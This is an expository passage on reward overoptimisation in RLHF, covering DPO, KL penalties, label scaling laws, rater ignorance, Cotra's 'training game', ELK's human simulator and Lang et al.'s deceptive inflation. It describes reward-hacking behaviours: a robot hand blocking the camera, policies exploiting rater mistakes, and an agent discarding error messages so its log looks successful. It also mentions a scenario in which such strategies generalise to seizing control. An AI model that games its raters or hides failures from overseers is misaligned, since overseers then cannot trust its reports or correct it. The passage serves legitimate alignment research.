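DPO can overoptimise a reward even though it trains no separate reward model. Its implicit reward is the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the comparisons constrain this reward only on the outputs they contain. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, the third of which nobody has rated. One rater prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. If the starting policy gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is smallest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 49% each therefore fits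 the data as well as one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%.

### What a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but had no measurable effect on the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as if they had stopped training sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty helps only when the developer sets it so that the policy settles near the peak gold score.

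A penalty also works only if a policy must move far from its starting point to exploit large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this condition fails when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, even though its outputs are on average no better.

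Suppose, for example, that outputs from the starting policy score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and that these extreme scores are all errors. Outputs that score above 10,000 then appear once in a trillion samples. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand samples raises the average reward by at least 10 points. These outputs become a billion times as likely, but the KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that factor, about 20.7, by their new probability of one in a thousand, which gives about 0.02 nats. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 samples also raises the average by at least 10 points, but requires only about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, each of these changes would require about 10 nats.

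When the reward has heavy tails, the penalised objective has no best policy, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's outputs is infinite for any penalty coefficient $\beta$. The outcome of training then depends on the details of the run. Kwa and colleagues show that the bad policies exist, but think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence without limit.

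Current reward models do not seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random token strings and chatbot replies. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, though one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A stronger search might find strings that gain more. Developers could rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap causes trouble where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of its biggest losses.

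Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. This seems to conflict with the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because outputs with large errors may also have features that make them bad. They show how much independence matters with a case where only outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have any error, and that error averages zero. If the errors are large enough, these middling outputs get nearly all the highest scores, and quality stays capped at one standard deviation above average however strict the selection. The other explanation they raise for the conflict is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open reward models don't.

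### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of data matters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

They derive it from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses among the relevant responses without regard to reward. However the trained policy uses the comparisons, its gain is at most

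$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ again comes from shifting a bell curve. A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations takes $\delta^2/2$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a shift of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The limit from $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when $M$ and $K$ are large.

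Quality therefore improves slowly with more labels. Leaving $p$ aside, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%. Doubling the ceiling means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from 10,000 to $10^{16}$. More labels don't raise the ceiling if $K$ is the smaller term, and more optimisation doesn't raise it if $\log M$ is. $K$ should therefore grow with $\log M$, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in labels, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. Since $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured, the law gives a rate of growth but not the right $K$ for a particular dataset.

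The bound levels off as $K$ grows but does not predict a fall. In the proof, the proxy gives every unrated response the average score, so further optimisation neither helps nor hurts. A neural network instead extrapolates to unrated responses and gives some of them scores that are far too high.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached under best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, almost the same as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. When they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around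 95 or 96%. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

In the human data from Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy also improved slowly. It rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the comparisons and by about 1.8 with each doubling of the model's size.

### What fresh labels can do

Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose all the pairs for labelling before they know anything about the rewards. Labels on outputs that the policy produces during training may be more useful. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why even unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs may not be enough. If no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, fitting the model means favouring accuracy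 on some outputs over accuracy on others. The parameters that best fit the starting policy's outputs are then generally not the best for the outputs the policy produces later.

New comparisons between current outputs would solve this, but collecting them takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to produce. To weight a pair, they divide each output's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then multiply the two ratios. After each retraining, they also measure the KL penalty from the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate on that policy's outputs. With a billion-parameter policy on the Reddit task, these changes raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9%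 to 73.6%, as judged by a gold model. Tuning the penalty's strength alone did not achieve as much.

The reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the penalty's reference point without changing the reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal. To keep them from varying too much, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01.

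Gao and colleagues estimate what fresh labels could add by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, cover a distance of $d/k$ apiece, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Relabelling thus adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score, which counteracts the erosion but leaves the losses in $\alpha$, including the regressional effect, unchanged. Taken literally, the formula also implies that ten rounds would make the peak ten times as high, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues derived the gain from relabelling but did not measure it, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short. Developers can also combine several reward models into an ensemble, which Aouad and colleagues list among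 the methods that mitigate overoptimisation.

### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues note that results from a synthetic setup may not carry over to real raters, for instance because reward models tend to make similar mistakes. But they say their main limitation is that the gold model both replaces the human rater and defines what counts as good. Rater error is therefore zero by construction, and the gap between the proxy and gold curves is entirely the proxy model's error. Real labellers sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want, as when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues say their experiments do not capture overoptimisation from this source. If a policy had found outputs that fooled the gold model, those outputs would have counted as improvements.

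## What raters do not know, and why more labels do not help

Unlike Gao and colleagues' gold model, real raters can be wrong, and some of their mistakes follow a pattern. With more labels, a reward model only learns that pattern more exactly. This problem appeared in two early experiments.

### A hand in front of a ball

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players using human preferences. People without expert knowledge compared short clips of the system's behaviour, and the system learned from their choices without access to the game score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method, a forerunner of today's RLHF. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an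 hour of a person's time.

Another robot had to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hold its hand just in front of the ball, between it and the camera, which looked to the raters much like grasping it. The two look alike because a camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres away appears in the picture at a distance from the centre proportional to $X/Z$, so a point half as far to the side and half as far away appears in the same place.

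A reward model that scored these clips highly correctly predicted the raters' judgments. Ten times as many comparisons would not have helped, because every new rater would have seen the clips from the same angle. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

### A summariser that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The main policies used 60,000 labels. During training, the researchers kept collecting labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times.

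The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. One, which would make the raters partly right, is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and a sentence lifted whole from an article is usually still true. When they checked 30 summaries of each type themselves, the copying policy was accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news. A model trained only on human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19 respectively, because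 it paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

Raters in a study by Ziegler and colleagues preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suggest that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy. It takes seconds to see that a sentence also appears in the article, and much longer to check that a paraphrase is faithful. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, though it fits the preferences they recorded.

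In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, more labels had no clear effect on the raters' verdicts. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 15,000 in 79% of comparisons, but beat one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. For news, the figures were 47% and 62%. Much of this variation may be noise. Even a steady improvement would have proved little, because the same pool of raters supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, a kind of evaluation the paper calls "perilous".

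OpenAI put more work into the labels for its next summarisation project, by Stiennon and colleagues. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a short review of that project, notes that the researchers hired a few contractors on flat pay instead of using crowd workers. Flat pay gives raters less reason to hurry.

### Four kinds of ignorance

The robot's raters could not see how far away the hand was. The summariser's raters had the whole article, but checking every sentence against it would have taken too long. Raters can also lack the knowledge to judge an output, or have to judge it before its consequences appear.

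| What the rater lacks | Example | What could correct the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A view of what happened | A hand held in front of a ball | A second camera or depth cues |
| Knowledge | A true answer that contradicts what the rater believes | Teaching, or an expert rater |
| Time | A paraphrase that takes ten minutes to check | A longer session |
| Later consequences | A quick fix that fails a year later | Waiting |

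A person can see every part of something without understanding how it works. Yudkowsky gives an example in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, even with another view of it or an extra hour, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time.

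Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, illustrates delayed consequences with diet pills and subprime loans, whose benefits are immediate and whose harms come later. An expert can sometimes foresee the harms, so knowledge can partly make up for not being able to wait. The kinds overlap in other ways too. An expert may infer from a shadow what the camera did not show, and a rater with a free month could learn enough chemistry to judge an answer about it. For a developer, the useful question is which of the four kinds would correct the verdict at the least expense. There is also a mathematical theory of limited views, with theorems about what training rewards when raters have them.

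### Noise, taste and manipulation

Not every questionable rating comes from ignorance. Some are random. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But random mistakes weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share $p$ of careful raters prefers the better output, and a random fraction $q$ of labels records the opposite choice, the recorded share is

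$$q + (1-2q)\,p,$$

which stays above one half whenever $p$ is above one half and $q$ is below it. With $p = 0.9$ and a third of the labels reversed, the recorded share is 63%. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.55, but the better output still scores higher, and more labels make this easier to detect.

Raters' ignorance can cause systematic errors as well as random ones. Suppose one of two proofs contains a flaw that no rater can find. If nothing else distinguishes the proofs, raters guess, and training favours neither. But if one proof has a neater layout, raters may judge by that instead. Their mistakes then consistently favour neater proofs, and a reward model can predict them.

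A preference is a matter of taste if the rater would keep it even with full information. The copied summaries are a hard case because one rater may choose them because they like the author's own words, and another because copying seems to guarantee accuracy. Both raters give the same labels. To tell them apart, a researcher could show both raters a paraphrase with proof that it is faithful. Only the rater who likes the original wording should still prefer the copy. If the developers want paraphrases anyway, they disagree with that rater about what makes a good summary, and more information will not settle that disagreement.

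A policy manipulates raters deliberately when it chooses an output because of the false belief it will cause. OpenAI describes the robot hand as a case of policies that "trick the evaluators", but the robot could have learned the behaviour without representing an evaluator, because it received a higher score whenever its hand happened to block the view. A researcher could look for the difference by moving the camera. A policy that had only learned a habit would keep putting the hand in the old place, while one that represented the raters' view might block the new view without further training. Habit is by far the more likely explanation for a small network that started from random movements, though the raters misjudge the same clips in either case.

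### Why a perfect model of the rater rewards the error

Some of raters' mistakes are predictable from the output. A reward model fitted to their ratings learns these mistakes too, and optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more common. So a reward model can predict raters perfectly and still reward outputs that mislead them.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. It requires that raters' mistakes tend to go in the same direction whenever an output has some recognisable feature, such as a copied sentence or an invented quotation, but raters need not be wrong often or about most things.

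The second premise follows from how developers fit the model. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers output $a$ to output $b$, and that the reward model assigns this choice a probability $m$. The average loss is

$$-p\log m-(1-p)\log(1-m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/m=(1-p)/(1-m)$, and so $m=p$. The loss is smallest when the model reproduces what raters do, including their mistakes.

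For example, raters might prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one 7 times in 10. The best-fitting reward model then scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher. With only 10 comparisons, there is about a 5% chance that most favour the right answer and the reward model ranks it higher by luck. With 100 comparisons, the chance is about one in 100,000. More labels make that luck less likely and bring the estimated gap closer to 0.85 points in favour of the wrong answer.

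If these are the only two answers to the prompt, the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{wrong})}{\pi^{*}(\text{right})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{wrong})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{right})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A policy that initially gave the wrong answer 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) now gives it 99.8% of the time (odds of about 530 to 1). Ziegler and colleagues also used a coefficient of 0.1 for news summaries, but they had rescaled their rewards, so the amount of optimisation is not directly comparable.

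With $\beta=1$, the share of wrong answers rises only to 21%. But with stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller $\beta$, even a much weaker bias can make wrong answers dominate. If raters prefer the wrong answer 52 times in 100, its share rises from 10% to 20% at $\beta=0.1$ and to 99.7% at $\beta=0.01$.

In the 7-in-10 case with $\beta=0.1$, raters would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's about 68% of the time (counting identical answers as ties), even though the share of right answers has fallen from 90% to 0.2%. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because raters would still prefer the wrong answer to the right one 7 times in 10.

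Developers might instead try to estimate the bias and subtract it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning rewards from comparisons, warns that leaving raters' systematic biases out of the model can lead to poor inferences about what they prefer, and suggests approximating those biases in future work. But developers can't estimate the bias from comparisons alone. Raters would make the same choices whether they overrate polished answers by 0.85 points or those answers really are 0.85 points better. To find out which is true, developers need some verdicts from people who can tell which answers are right.

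Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers therefore predicts these errors, and it also predicts higher scores for outputs that cause them. He concludes that a system which perfectly learned and maximised the rewards people give would kill them. This conclusion also requires that the system be powerful enough to do so and that the highest-rated outputs be lethal. One can accept that training rewards predictable mistakes without accepting either of these assumptions.

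### Training on misjudged episodes

In the cases so far, the policy did not need to understand its raters. Cotra's essay imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a wide range of tasks, until Alex can do scientific research and understands the psychology of the people who rate it. When raters are wrong and Alex has better information, an honest answer gets less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have got more reward by lying about heliocentrism, or at least softening its answer.

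Even a few misjudged episodes put honesty at a disadvantage. Suppose raters misjudge one episode in 100, rewarding a false answer and rejecting the true one. A policy that always tells the truth collects 99 rewards. A policy that tells the truth in those 99 episodes and gives the false answer in the other collects 100. Cotra calls this second strategy "playing the training game". If the developers removed every misjudged episode, the two policies would tie, so the rewards would still not favour the honest one.

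She doesn't think small manipulations during training would do much direct harm, since employees and advertisers do similar things all the time. She worries that the same strategy could generalise to seizing control once the system has more power. That prediction depends on assumptions she sets out in advance, including that the company keeps building more powerful models and takes only obvious precautions. She also calls the exact story very unlikely. But the reward advantage exists wherever a policy can tell which episodes its raters will misjudge.

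### The human simulator

A system that has more information than its raters might be able to tell them what they are missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to do this. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond.

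To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to answer the questions confidently themselves, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes people can't follow.

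At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the system's internal state into human terms. If the system represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and reports whether that place is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every simple scene. When a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera undetectably, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

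As Christiano and colleagues point out, any mistake in the training answers favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. If people answer 10,000 questions and get 50 wrong, the translator disagrees with 50 of the training answers and a perfect simulator disagrees with none. With 100,000 questions and the same error rate, the translator disagrees with 500, so the extra labels increase the simulator's advantage even though it is the wrong reporter.

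Christiano and colleagues assume for most of their report that the training answers contain no mistakes. Even then, the honest reporter and the simulator have the same loss, and the labels do not determine which one training produces. The researchers want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that training is not guaranteed to produce the honest reporter. The researchers do not claim that it will produce the simulator, or estimate how often real training would go wrong.

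### Averaging over many raters

Many biases differ from rater to rater and cancel out in a large group. If half the raters prefer the polished wrong answer 7 times in 10 and the other half prefer the plain right one just as often, the pooled labels split evenly between the two answers.

Averaging labels does not help when all the raters lack the same information. Everyone who judged the robot hand saw it through the same camera. A majority vote can even make a shared mistake more likely. If each rater is independently wrong 70% of the time, the majority of three raters is wrong 78% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong 90% of the time. Voting helps only on questions where each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

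In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra accepts that more varied raters would make it harder for a policy to predict who is judging it, and might therefore make the policy less manipulative. But the policy could still detect clues about a rater's knowledge and politics. Some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone, and some mistakes take more investigation to find than any rater would do.

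### The advantage of the truth

Another objection is that the truth is usually easier to defend, because a single contradiction with something the rater knows can expose a wrong answer. This probably explains why training on human ratings improves answers as much as it does. But optimisation acts on each question separately, so it can still favour a wrong answer on the questions where the truth is harder to defend.

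Suppose raters prefer the right answer 80% of the time on 95 of 100 prompts, and the wrong answer 70% of the time on the other five. Before training, the policy answers each prompt wrongly 10% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives almost no wrong answers on the 95 prompts and almost only wrong answers on the other five. The overall share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 5%. But nearly all the remaining wrong answers are on prompts where raters usually prefer them to the right ones, so checks by the same raters are unlikely to expose them.

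Developers could try to give true answers more of an advantage by requiring the policy to justify what it says. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. She is less hopeful about economics or public policy, where evidence supports several readings and people can be wrong about which arguments are good. A medieval churchman, for example, would have judged a claim about the heavens by its agreement with scripture, so requiring justifications would have taught the policy to quote scripture more persuasively.

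Methods such as debate try to break a hard question into parts small enough for anyone to judge. In 2022 Cotra knew of only one systematic test, with people as the debaters, and its conclusion was that dishonest debaters often had a way to win. She adds that even a method that works may cost more than ordinary human feedback, which would tempt developers to skip the method.

### Whether honesty is easier to learn

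Training does not always find the policy with the highest reward. Ziegler and colleagues compared one of their policies with an estimate of the best possible policy at the same KL divergence. After 2 million practice outputs, their policy's reward was still significantly lower, although longer training closed most of the gap. If honesty is a simple strategy and adapting to raters' mistakes is complicated, a policy might stay honest even though it earns slightly less reward.

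Cotra finds this objection unconvincing. She argues that it would be risky to rely on a training method being strong enough to produce a transformative system but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward. Researchers could test the objection by showing that a model has some capability, then predicting that rewarding the model for using it will instead produce some other specific behaviour. If such predictions came true many times in different areas, she would take the objection more seriously.

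In both early experiments, the mistake that raters rewarded was also the easier behaviour. Copying a sentence takes less skill than paraphrasing it, and holding a hand in front of a ball takes less skill than grasping it. But these systems were weak, and for a capable model the right answer may be just as easy to give as the one its raters expect.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make honest reporting the easier option. One is to compare a reporter's answers across similar scenes. If it mentions tampering only where a person could notice it, it is probably a human simulator. They argue that a dishonest reporter might learn to pass such checks, but they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some check of this kind could work. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's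 internal state. A human simulator can also satisfy this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

The simulator may also be easy to build. A system that predicts the world well already needs a good model of the people in it, and the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues think the simulator could be simpler than honest translation even without reusing that model, particularly if the system's model of the world is much more detailed than a person's.

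### Mistakes that come to light

Raters don't have to catch every mistake at once. OpenAI noticed what the robot hand was doing and changed the scene, and Ziegler and colleagues found the copying by comparing the summaries with their sources. Once developers find a mistake, they can replace the high reward with a large penalty.

This can work even if most mistakes stay hidden. Suppose that a misleading answer earns 1 point if nobody finds the problem and loses $c$ points if someone does, while the honest answer earns nothing. If developers find the problem with probability $q$, the misleading answer earns on average

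$$(1-q)-qc,$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$. With a 10-point penalty, finding one mistake in 11 is enough to break even, and anything above that makes honesty pay.

The calculation assumes that the policy cannot predict which mistakes developers will find. If half of all misleading answers belong to a recognisable type that nobody investigates, the penalties discourage the other half and leave that type with its full reward. Cotra therefore expects later corrections to remove most everyday bad behaviour, but not to stop a capable policy from exploiting whatever goes undetected.

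Raters also discover some mistakes too late to affect training. One of Cotra's examples is a system that makes a company's supply chain more efficient from day to day but less able to cope with rare shortages. If the company rates the system every month and a serious shortage happens once every 20 years, the system could receive 240 good ratings before the first bad one.

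## Learning from a rater who sees only part of what happened

When a language model searches the web or runs commands, the people who rate its answers may never see what it read or ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what training on such ratings rewards. They assume a rater who knows what is good and has the time and skill to judge it, but doesn't see everything that happened.

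### The return a rater believes in

In their model, a policy acts in an environment that passes through a sequence of states, $\vec{s} = s_0, \dots, s_T$. Each state has a true reward $R(s)$, and the sum of these rewards over the episode is the true return $G(\vec{s})$. The policy sees each state in full, but the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a camera image or a line in a log. An observation function $O$ determines this observation and may give the same one for different states.

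From the whole sequence of observations, $\vec{o}$, the rater forms a belief $B(\vec{s}\mid\vec{o})$, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that might have occurred. The rater then values the episode at its average return under this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B\big(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}').$$

Suppose a log fits two episodes, one worth 10 points and the other −2, and the rater thinks them equally likely. The believed return $G_{\text{obs}}$ is then 4, whichever episode took place. The rater error for the episode is $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, where $G$ is the actual return.

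When the rater compares two episodes, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of preferring $\vec{s}$ to $\vec{s}'$ as $\sigma(G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}'))$. A standard reward model uses the same formula, but treats the rater as having seen everything. With enough comparisons, it matches the rater's choice probabilities exactly. Because $\sigma$ never gives the same probability for two different gaps, the gaps between its scores must equal the gaps in believed return. The reward model therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and training maximises

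$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\sim\pi}\big[G(\vec{s})\big].$$

The reward model predicts the rater perfectly here, so the model error is zero. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same problem because it fits the same rater's choices.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

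To describe how the resulting policies go wrong, Lang and colleagues split the rater error into two parts:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

$E^{+}$ is the amount by which the rater overestimates an episode, and $E^{-}$ is the amount by which the rater underestimates it. A bar marks the average over a policy's episodes. If right answers are worth 1, wrong answers are worth 0, and the rater is always certain, then $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar{E}^{-}$ is the share that are right but rejected.

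Both failures are defined by comparison with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than for the reference policy. The rater overestimates the policy's work more, and the policy looks better overall.
- **Overjustification** means that $\bar{E}^{-}$ and $J$ are both lower. The rater underestimates the policy's work less, but the true return has fallen.

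Overjustification is less obviously a problem, because informing a rater is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on details instead, the adviser is better informed but they have no time left to plan.

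Neither definition mentions intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without representing the rater's beliefs. The policy that put the robot hand in front of the ball probably did so.

Their main theorem concerns deterministic observations, where a given state always produces the same observation. Let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and let $\pi^{*}$ be one that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^{*}$.

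The proof starts from the fact that $E^{+} - E^{-} = G_{\text{obs}} - G$ in every episode. Averaging over episodes gives

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^{*}$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which requires $\bar{E}^{+}$ to rise or $\bar{E}^{-}$ to fall. A rise in $\bar{E}^{+}$ alongside the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar{E}^{-}$ alongside the lower $J$ is overjustification.

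The argument works for any beliefs the rater holds, sensible or not. But it doesn't establish how much true return the policy loses, and even a tiny rise in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation.

The definition of overjustification is also broader than its name suggests, as an example from Lang and colleagues shows. In a version with made-up numbers, an action worth 10 points looks the same as a disaster worth −100, so a rater who thinks them equally likely values both at −45. Two other actions, worth 6 and 4, look the same as each other, and the rater values both at 5. But attempts at the action worth 4 sometimes end in the disaster, which lowers their average rating. Training therefore selects the action worth 6, which the rater underestimates by only 1 point, compared with 55 for the best action. This counts as overjustification, although the policy did nothing to show its work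 and only avoided a good action that looks like a disaster.

### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

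The agent can also add a short instruction to the command so that error messages are discarded. The log still shows a success, but after a failure it looks just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. A hidden failure loses the agent an extra $r$ points, because the rater would object to the concealment. Let $p$ be the probability that the installation succeeds, and $h$ the probability that a rater who sees a silent log assigns to a hidden failure.

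With $r = 1$, the total is −4 after a visible failure, −5 after a hidden one, and 1 after stopping with the drivers. If $h$ is 50%, the rater values a silent log at $0.5\times(-5) + 0.5\times 1 = -2$. A hidden failure therefore looks better to the rater than a visible one, although its total is lower. The table gives the average returns for two of the cases Lang and colleagues tested.

| After the drivers, the agent | True return ($p=50\%$, $h=50\%$) | Believed return | True return ($p=10\%$, $h=90\%$) | Believed return |
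|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, logging errors is best, but training favours hiding them. The rater overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and never overestimates the honest one, so this is deceptive inflation. Hiding pays as long as a silent log looks better than a visible failure, which requires

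$$1 - h(5+r) > -4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r=1$, the rater must be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before training favours honest logging. With $r=5$, the threshold is 50%, because the rater penalises a suspicious silence more heavily.

When the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious rater who sees no output from the installation assumes that the agent has hidden a failure. Training then favours overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation, even though it will probably fail, because the error message would show the rater that nothing is hidden.

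Making the rater less suspicious would not solve the problem. Stopping always produces a silent log, whereas hiding errors produces a silent log only after a failure and otherwise a log that shows success. Hiding errors therefore looks better to the rater than stopping by $p\,(10 + h(5+r))$ points, which is positive at every level of suspicion. When $p$ is below one third, ordinary RLHF can't find the best policy.

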